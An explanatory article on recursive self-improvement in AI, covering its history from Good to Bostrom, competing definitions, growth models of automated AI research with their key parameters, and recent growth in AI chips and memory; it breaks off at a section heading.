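# Self-improving learning systems, shared machine knowledge and the pace of AI progress

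## The claim and the ideas behind it

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a claim in two parts. The first is that AI systems are beginning to improve the way AI learns, and that this, together with growing processing power and storage, will speed up progress. The second is that machines have an advantage in spreading what they learn, because a program can pass a new skill to a million other machines as a file, while people must teach one another one at a time. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a version of the first part in 1965, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued for both in the 2000s. By 2026 the companies that build the leading models were describing their own work in similar terms.

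The two parts of the claim can be true or false independently. Machines could share everything they learn and still run short of better ideas, and a laboratory could speed up even if its machines shared nothing they learned.

### A network that learns and is then copied

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that use a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights until the outputs are good. The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the weights in response to data, and the network's learned knowledge is whatever it can do as a result of training.

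The smallest network has one weight. Suppose it predicts how many minutes a delivery takes by multiplying the distance in kilometres by that weight, and deliveries actually take three minutes per kilometre. The weight starts at 1. For a two-kilometre delivery that took six minutes, the network predicts two, which is four too few. The learning algorithm multiplies the error by the distance and by a small "step size", here 0.1, and adds the result to the weight. The result is 4 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the weight becomes 1.8. Two more rounds with the same delivery raise it to 2.28 and then 2.57, and further rounds bring it closer to 3.

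If somebody types 2.57 into a second machine that runs the same program, that machine will predict delivery times exactly as well as the first, though it has never processed a delivery. Large models take longer to copy because they have billions of weights, but the process is still copying a file. Both machines must use the numbers in the same way, however. A machine that measured distance in miles would make bad predictions with the same weight.

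After training a model, developers deploy it, or put it to use, usually with its weights frozen. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. In SWE-bench, for example, a model is given the code of a real software project and a real bug report, and it succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an account of AI-assisted research, reports that SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years.

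### Three things that can get better

When the weight in the example moves from 1 to 2.57, the network's learned knowledge improves, but its learning algorithm stays the same. Raising the step size to 0.2 would improve the algorithm. With the same data and machine, the first correction would then take the weight from 1 to 2.6, further than three corrections took it before. But a step size of 0.5 is too large, because the weight jumps to 5, falls back to 1, and keeps alternating between the two forever.

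So someone has to search for a good step size, and that search is a third thing that can improve. For most of the history of AI, people searched by trial, error and argument. Meta-learning instead uses a learning process to find or improve another learning algorithm. If a search that once took a thousand trials came to take ten, the process for finding learning algorithms would be better, even if it found the same algorithm.

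People use "AI improving AI" to mean any of these, often without distinguishing them. The philosopher Toby Ord gives several examples of AI's part in AI research, and they are of different kinds. In 2016 Andrychowicz and colleagues used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, which improved learning itself. In 2022 Fawzi and colleagues used AI to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a network's running time. That reduces the computation needed for training but doesn't change what a network learns from each example. Language models that write code for the next model could contribute to any of the three.

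The first part of the claim requires an improvement in how AI learns, or in how people and machines find ways for it to learn. More learned knowledge does not count by itself, but it may lead to such an improvement, because what today's models have learned about programming and machine learning is what makes them useful to researchers looking for better algorithms.

### Good, Engelbart, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom

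The loop comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, and the next improvement might be harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and adds that a shortage of some other input could break the loop.

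Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, added the idea of levels and applied it to organisations. *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2003) calls a company's ordinary business its "A" activity, the effort to do A better "B", and the effort to do B better "C". Returns on B eventually fall, and C is the remedy because a gain in C multiplies through B and then A, like compound interest. *Doug Engelbart’s Design for Knowledge-Based Organizations* (Seybold, 1992) reports Engelbart's own phrase for this, "getting better at getting better". The levels correspond roughly to learned knowledge, learning algorithms and the search for learning algorithms. However, Engelbart wanted computers to augment groups of people and expected people to keep doing the improving.

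In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presented the self-improvement loop as a law of history. He calculated that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He gave two reasons: each generation of tools helps to build the next, and success attracts more resources, so that the growth rate itself grows. But if more money and more engineers arrive each year, progress can speed up even though no engineer finds more than before. We therefore cannot tell from the curve alone whether a technology is driving its own improvement or people are spending more and more to improve it.

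The popular version of the second part of the claim also comes from Kurzweil. *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008) uses learning French as an example. A person who learns French cannot download it to someone else, because the learning consists of patterns of connections among brain cells that nobody can read out and transfer. Kurzweil wrote that machines would share what they learn with billions of others at once.

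Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on the risks of AI, described a feedback loop inside the machine itself. Humanity has accumulated science and tools while its brains stayed much the same, but an AI could rewrite the functions it thinks with, then use the improved ones to rewrite them again. Critics replied that such feedback is not new, since computers have long helped to design computers. In a post of 1 December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving process of this kind should either flatline or "FOOM", and that anything resembling human-scale progress was extremely unlikely. AI's growing role in AI research has so far produced neither outcome, although Yudkowsky could fairly answer that people are still part of the loop. By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem, which seems the better way to put it.

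In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the advantages a digital mind would have over a biological one. Two of them concern sharing. Software can be duplicated exactly, and copies can exchange memories as data, so each soon has what any of them has learned. Bostrom was right to list these separately, because copying a finished network is easy, as the delivery example shows, but keeping many copies synchronized while each continues to learn is harder. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has since restated the argument in terms of weights.

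### Three patterns of growth

"Speeding up" can mean several things, which three imaginary futures for algorithmic efficiency can illustrate with numbers. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level of ability, relative to a past date. In each future, it starts at 1 today.

| Pattern | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
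| Steady exponential growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| A single speed-up | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

Under steady exponential growth, efficiency doubles every year throughout. This can look like acceleration because the yearly gains get bigger, but the growth rate stays the same. In the second row, something happens after year 2, perhaps the arrival of good coding assistants, and efficiency quadruples every year from then on. The growth rate rises once and then stays constant. In the third row, the yearly multiplier keeps rising, from two to three to four and onwards.

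The acceleration in the third row is self-sustaining only if the rate keeps rising while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Without that condition, a company could produce the same numbers by hiring ever faster. Self-sustaining acceleration is also hard to identify from a short record. Between years 2 and 3, efficiency quadruples in both the second and third rows, so an observer with data for that year alone could not tell a one-off improvement from the start of a runaway process.

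In a still more extreme case, ability approaches infinity by a fixed date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this case. Ord points out that growth can be faster than any exponential without approaching infinity by a fixed date, and that even people who use models with such a date mostly expect reality to depart from the model before then.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

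All three patterns are called "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, sorted the competing definitions in a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. It found that everyone uses the term to mean some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's account, reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

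The loosest of these definitions fits every row of the table. It includes computers that help engineers design the next computers, even if progress only continues at its old exponential pace. Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology in human history would count under such a definition. A single speed-up also qualifies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term for AI's contribution to faster AI research, without requiring the pace to keep rising, and Ord deliberately includes cases where progress only speeds up by some multiple or where the gains soon fade. Lambert's definition includes only growth of the third kind, but leaves open whether outside inputs are also growing.

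Favaro and Clark's definition matches no row because it concerns who does the work. A laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if each discovery made the next one much harder, and one full of people could speed up a great deal. Clark seems to have recognised this difficulty. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a June 2026 newsletter in which Clark separates a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in laboratories' productivity.

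Writers also disagree about what the "self" is. Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that in 2008 Yudkowsky meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, and that when AI researchers build a new model, that is a different process with different consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the loop can run through many AI agents, people, automated tests and computers together. It also warns that more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a test for a sustained process. Each system must help build a successor that is better at improving AI, so that a similar gain takes less work or the same resources produce a bigger gain. This must continue from one system to the next, so a single improved successor is not enough.

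The significance of a claim about recursive self-improvement (RSI) depends on which of these definitions is used. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI wrote in 2026 of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in its systems. This is true and unremarkable under the loosest definition, but under Lambert's it would be among the most important facts in the world. For this reason, METR's researchers stopped using RSI as a technical term and instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

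### What each kind of evidence could show

Mathematical models of growth can identify how strong the feedback would have to be, but researchers still have to measure how strong it is. Historical records of computing power, research staff and algorithmic efficiency can help by showing how much progress each extra unit of effort produced, and whether ideas have been getting harder to find. People did nearly all of that research, though, and AI systems that do research may not follow the same pattern.

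Experiments can show directly that a system can find a better learning algorithm. But the more of the self-improvement loop the experimenters supply, the less an experiment shows about whether AI could run the whole loop itself. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, says that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. An experiment with a goal and a score fixed in advance addresses neither problem.

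Files can be copied, so the uncertain step in the second part of the claim is combining what copies learn separately. Suppose one copy of a network that estimates delivery times trains in a crowded city and settles on four minutes per kilometre, while another trains in the country and settles on two. Their average of three is wrong in both places. Researchers can run experiments to find out when combining such lessons works, but they have to examine deployed systems to learn whether companies do it and how quickly a lesson from one user or robot reaches the rest.

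Staff surveys can pick up effects that no benchmark captures, such as work that people would never have attempted without AI, but they measure what people believe about their own productivity. Expert forecasts are even less direct evidence, and mainly show how much informed people disagree. Benchmarks measure models well enough, but Anthropic concedes that they cannot show how much those models speed up AI development, so it uses internal company records for that.

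Analysts could use such records to detect a speed-up while it is happening. To tell whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, they would also have to subtract the effect of the chips and staff the company added over the same months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances their models produce.

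## Growth models of self-improving research

Such figures mean little without a model of how research turns into progress. In a toy model, a computer has room for one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power an AI researcher needs, so after two months the same computer can run two of them. If the next halving takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each halving instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings of the workforce take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in the model the workforce becomes infinite after eight months.

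The example comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI. Ideas get harder to find in both versions of the example, but progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it needs more.

### From Jones's formula to a closed loop

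Most growth models of AI research start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. Applied to algorithmic efficiency, it reads:

new ideas per year = constant × (research effort)^λ × (efficiency)^(1−β)

"New ideas" here means the yearly gain in efficiency. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its output of ideas. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by efficiency gives the growth rate, which is proportional to (research effort)^λ divided by (efficiency)^β.

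A laboratory with a constant staff therefore slows down. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as long as the last. To keep a steady pace, the laboratory has to multiply its research effort by 2^(β/λ) for every doubling of efficiency. Economists summarise this in the return to research, r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. For each doubling of efficiency, effort has to double if r = 1, grow 2.4-fold if r = 0.8, and grow 1.8-fold if r = 1.2.

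When AI does all the research, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, since a program that needs half the computing power can run in twice as many copies. If computing power stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency therefore doubles research effort. With r at 1.2, the laboratory needs only 1.8 times the effort to double efficiency again in the same time, so the next doubling comes sooner. With r at 0.8, it needs 2.4 times the effort, so the next doubling takes longer.

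Algebra gives the same answer. If research effort is replaced with "computing power × efficiency", the growth rate is proportional to (efficiency)^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. That factor is below 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1. The table shows the results for β = 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| Return to research (r) | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
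|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | 90 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 167 months |

Ten doublings make efficiency about a thousand times higher. In the top row, infinitely many further doublings would take another 90 months in total, so efficiency in this version of the model becomes infinite by a fixed date. It would again be hard to tell the three versions apart from a short record, since their first three doublings together take 34, 36 and 39 months respectively.

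Progress can also be fast when the return is below 1. Forethought considers a case where full automation has cut the doubling time for AI software to one month and the return, r, is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. For a while, an initial jump in research effort can matter more than whether the loop sustains itself.

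The AI researchers in this model increase in number but not in ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord, by contrast, argues that because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, a model that counts only efficiency gives something like a lower bound on what full automation could do. The two points are compatible. Numbers are a poor substitute for ability as long as some research is beyond AI altogether, and once AI can do all of it, the model leaves out a large source of further gains.

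### How strong the loop is now

People still do much of the research, so a doubling of efficiency does not yet double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with two links: better algorithms make models more able, and more able models add to research effort. They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one percent. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

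return to research × elasticity of research effort to ability × elasticity of ability to efficiency > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and chips for experiments have also roughly tripled. They estimate the last term from how ECI scores rise with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as the same multiple of compute. Because they define ability as the exponential of the ECI score, the elasticity is 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point would have to raise research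 effort by about 15%.

There is almost no direct evidence on the middle term. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from two Claude models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that all of the four-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff have reported arrived over those 16 points. Growth of 9% per point compounds to about four-fold over 16 points, so the middle term is about 0.09 and the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6.

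A value of 0.6 means that each gain in efficiency leads to a smaller one. For example, a tripling of efficiency adds about seven ECI points, which raises research effort 1.9-fold. With a return of 1, that extra effort eventually yields another 1.9-fold gain in efficiency, which then leads to a gain of about 1.4-fold. AI raises the level of efficiency a good deal, but the effect fades unless people keep adding staff and chips.

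The 9% estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the four-fold figure is very likely too high, and research effort also includes experiments, so a four-fold gain in what staff get done would be a smaller gain in effort. But they also expect the middle term to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for researchers than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points would not show such a rise. If the whole four-fold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold.

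The result is just as sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows ten-fold a year if every kind of algorithmic improvement is counted, but they calibrate their model with three-fold growth. The first row below is their calibration. The other two rows are a simple extension, not in their paper, that keeps the growth of research effort at three-fold a year.

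| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Effort needed per ECI point | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The return to research is the log of efficiency growth divided by the log of effort growth, so six-fold efficiency growth and three-fold effort growth give ln 6 / ln 3, or 1.6. With ten-fold efficiency growth, the same staff reports would put the loop above the threshold. But both cases assume that effort still grows only three-fold, which is generous. If efficiency is growing faster because AI systems are doing more of the research, then research effort has grown faster too, and the return may not have risen. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise, over six months, in the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally. They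 left this out of their calibration because nobody outside the company knows how much of its research spending goes to this use.

### Parallel workers and scarce chips

Several factors could weaken the loop as AI takes over more of the work. One, already in Jones's formula, is the diminishing return from adding researchers who work in parallel. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden set λ at 0.6, so 30 times as many parallel researchers supply only 7.7 times as much useful labour.

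There are two replies. First, AI researchers can become faster as well as more numerous, and one researcher who thinks 30 times faster has no colleagues whose work it might duplicate. Second, r is λ divided by β, so any estimate of r from the history of a field in which companies hired ever more people already includes the penalty for duplicated work, and subtracting it again would count it twice. The penalty does affect how quickly the pace changes. If λ and β in the worked example both halve, r stays at 1.2, but ten doublings take 103 months instead of 90.

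Computing power for experiments is a more serious problem, because ideas about training have to be tried out. How serious it is depends on whether clever researchers can make up for scarce chips. Davidson and Houlden use the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard one in economics:

research effort = (labour)^α × (compute)^(1−α)

With α at 0.5, their choice, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the effort on the same chips, and there is no limit to how far this can go. A more general formula, called CES for "constant elasticity of substitution", allows for a limit:

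research effort = [a × (labour)^ρ + (1−a) × (compute)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight on labour is a, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, both inputs are needed, and adding labour while compute is fixed cannot raise effort above a cap. The table compares the two formulas with equal weights on labour and compute and ρ at −0.2, only slightly below zero.

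| Labour multiplied by | Effort, Cobb-Douglas | Effort, CES with ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 24 times |
| Any amount | No cap | Never more than 32 times |

When labour grows ten-fold, the two formulas nearly agree. Laboratories have only produced data on changes of about that size, and attempts to estimate the substitution from these data have been inconclusive. But forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on the lower rows, where the formulas differ enormously. Under the CES version, self-sustaining acceleration must eventually stop, because research effort levels off near a 30-fold increase while ideas keep getting harder to find. That increase could still produce a great deal of progress before then.

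Davidson and Houlden also answer this point. As companies bought more chips, the models worth experimenting on grew too, so the number of near-full-size experiments researchers could run has not increased. Progress continued anyway, which suggests that a fixed stock of chips would slow it less than the raw figures imply. Forethought's earlier study adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That would raise the cap as efficiency improves. This argument works well for experiments that keep the same purpose while needing less compute, but it is weaker if each new generation of algorithms has to be tested on a larger model.

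Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they help at all. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. A laboratory with 100 units of training compute would then gain from better efficiency only until efficiency reached 100. The evidence behind this worry is that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that companies were expanding their computing power and so had good reason to look for algorithms that work at large scale. If new chips stopped arriving, researchers might look for a different kind of algorithm.

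### Work that only people can do

Tadepalli applies the CES formula to the tasks that make up research instead of to labour and chips. At any date, AI can do some share of the tasks and people have to do the rest. The central assumption is that tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.61). If AI can do half of the tasks, research can reach at most about six times what the same people would produce alone, however many AI systems the laboratory runs, because the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. If AI can do nine-tenths of them, the limit is about 370 times.

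The reply is that the human-only share keeps shrinking. Acceleration can sustain itself without the share reaching zero, as long as the share falls fast enough to keep raising the ceiling. But more automation isn't enough. When AI learns new tasks on a fixed stock of chips, the same computing power must cover more work, and only greater efficiency increases the number of AI researchers. Tadepalli therefore derives two returns, one for efficiency and one for capability, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency return is 1.07, based on growth of about 2.5-fold a year in the running efficiency of models and about 2.4-fold in research staff. The capability return is 3.45.

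The second number depends on several assumptions. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Tadepalli combines the growth of that horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's suite of 96 test tasks, and infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. This assumes that AI research hours are spread over long and short tasks as they are in the suite, which nobody can check because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tasks that METR can set and score may also be easier to automate than the rest of a researcher's job.

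When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli points out that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency growth mattered most. Both returns exceeded 1 in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. The model leaves out the need for experimental compute, which is an obstacle beyond those it includes.

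### The time each round takes

The formulas so far treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to train a new model before the model can help. Ord calls the time taken by one round of improvement the "generation time". If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so ability cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

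Ord retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows what the infinite case requires. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. This happens only because each doubling takes half as long as the last, without limit. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines can take decades, and designing a better pretraining method takes months. It is hard to see either of these times shrinking to nothing.

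Faster-than-exponential growth can still happen with a minimum generation time. Ord thinks the growth rate could plausibly climb while automation shortens the generations, settle at a much higher level once they can't get any shorter, and fall as the technology nears its limits. Of the three patterns of growth, this would look like self-sustaining acceleration at first but turn out to be a long speed-up.

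Davidson and Houlden tested a milder version of the same objection. In one variant of their simulation, developers have to retrain each new system from scratch and use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. The results hardly changed. This is consistent with Ord's argument, because Davidson and Houlden's main results concern a few years' progress happening in one year, which doesn't require the generation time to approach zero.

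### Narrow gains

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help a model improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make it valuable in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities contribute to self-improvement, so efficiency gains could accelerate while models improved slowly or not at all at most other work. This is most likely if AI is especially good at problems where a computer can easily check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and lacks the data to learn messier jobs.

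The same unevenness could stall the loop. Suppose training consists of two steps that each take half of the computation, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computation, training would be only twice as efficient. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress temporarily meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

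They also give reasons why narrow progress may not stay narrow. Work with easily checked answers includes much of programming and mathematics, so even a narrow acceleration would have large effects. And a system that only optimises benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything. This is much more likely if the benchmark rewards learning quickly in unfamiliar settings than if it rewards only a cheaper training run.

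### What the simulations produce

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI replaces every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able systems that each think 30 times faster, while the company's computing power stays fixed. They assume that software, defined as every source of progress other than more compute, has recently accounted for half of all AI progress. They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of overall AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would.

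Four inputs drive these results, and Davidson and Houlden describe the whole exercise as strongly influenced by guesswork:

| Input | Range | Median | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Small surveys of researchers, and a Cobb-Douglas calculation that gives 15 times |
| Return to research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | An estimate for image recognition, with five adjustments |
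| Room for improvement, in years of recent progress | 6 to 16 | 11 | Mostly guesses about how far learning could surpass the human brain |
| Gain from parallel labour (λ × α) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Judgement |

Davidson and Houlden make large adjustments to the estimated return to research. They raise the estimate for image recognition from 1.4 to about 4 to allow for gains in ability and for improvements made after the main training run, then lower it to 1.2 because computing power will be fixed and easy ideas will have run out. Each adjustment has a reason, but different judgements on one or two of them would put the median below 1. The estimate of the room for improvement is even more speculative. For example, they estimate that better-quality training data could bring a gain of anywhere from 3-fold to 300-fold.

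Their headline result depends less on self-sustaining acceleration than it may seem to. The median initial speed-up is eight-fold, which gives eight years of software progress in one year. Software is only half of overall progress, so this counts as four years, enough to pass the three-year mark even if the pace never rose again. In the simulation, the return to research falls steadily as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the available doublings, and progress then slows. So the 60% is mostly a forecast of a big speed-up when companies fully automate research, while the 20% depends much more on progress continuing to accelerate and on the limits being far away.

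The loop looks stronger once it includes the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that help one another, as when better chips speed up work on software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity, meaning growth to infinity by a fixed date, within six years. They calibrated the simulation to recent trends in AI, but they assume full automation of software research, and that assumption is the one most in doubt. Their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's condition on capability.

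Computing power grows in this model, so the six-year result doesn't show that software could accelerate on its own. A companion piece from Forethought puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, not simulation results. The two chip loops also involve factories and machinery, so they would probably take longer to have an effect.

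*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the average number of new cases that each case of an infection causes. An infection spreads if this number is above 1. For AI research, Burtsev defines it as the boost that a small improvement gives to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next model, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When the result is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Buying more chips or hiring more people speeds up progress but does not change the number. The number could pass 1 well before anybody noticed an acceleration.

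Burtsev finds that the length of the development cycle limits the speed of amplification. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.2-fold every six months, or 1.44-fold a year, however much research goes on in between. The amplification can also be temporary. In Burtsev's reference scenario, research is twice as hard to advance halfway to the limits of the current approach as it is at the start, and five times as hard at four-fifths of the way. If the boost from each improvement stayed the same, a laboratory that began with a reproduction number of 1.5 would be down to 0.75 at the halfway point. A new approach could raise the limits and restart the process. Burtsev chose both the rate at which research gets harder and the points at which the scenario places human-level and superhuman AI as illustrative assumptions, so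 the model cannot be used to predict dates.

The model also covers several laboratories that learn from one another through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. If an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to later gains worth 0.7 of the original at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, neither laboratory could sustain growth alone. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so improvements would keep growing as they pass back and forth.

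## What growth in processing power and storage has contributed

Most of the simulations above hold computing power fixed to see whether software could accelerate alone. Real developers, however, have been buying more chips every year. This makes it hard to test directly whether growing hardware speeds up progress, because researchers first have to separate the effects of the extra chips from those of better methods.

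### What the chips and the memory do

Developers use processing power to train models, try out research ideas, and run finished models for customers and their own staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for the training runs that produced its public models. The other 90% was experimental compute, meaning training that never directly shaped a public product.

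Storage holds the training data, the weights of finished models, the saved states from which an interrupted training run can restart, and the notes and files that AI agents look up while they work. Ordinary disks are enough for most of this, but a running model's weights have to sit in fast memory next to the processor. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, Nvidia's H200 chip carries 141 gigabytes of such memory and its newer B300 carries 288, so this model would need eight of the older chips or four of the newer ones just to hold its weights. The remaining memory holds the text that each copy is working on, so memory also limits how many copies can run at once.

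### How fast the hardware has grown

Hardware was improving quickly long before the AI boom. In a 2011 *Science* paper, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that between 1986 and 2007 the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year and its stored information by 23% a year. At those rates, computing capacity grew about 15,000-fold over the 21 years and stored information nearly 80-fold.

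The number of AI chips has grown much faster. To add up different kinds, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of them were already running. Exact totals aren't available because chip companies don't consistently publish exact sales.

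The growth rate has fallen, however. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about six-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for hardware. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown faster, by roughly five-fold a year since 2020 in Epoch AI's estimate, though developers have disclosed little about their training runs since 2024.

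Memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Four big chip designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and fast memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% to 63% in two years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, and the spending on memory seems to have contributed to the difference. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million simultaneous agents based on leading models, or billions based on efficient open models.

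### Dividing the credit

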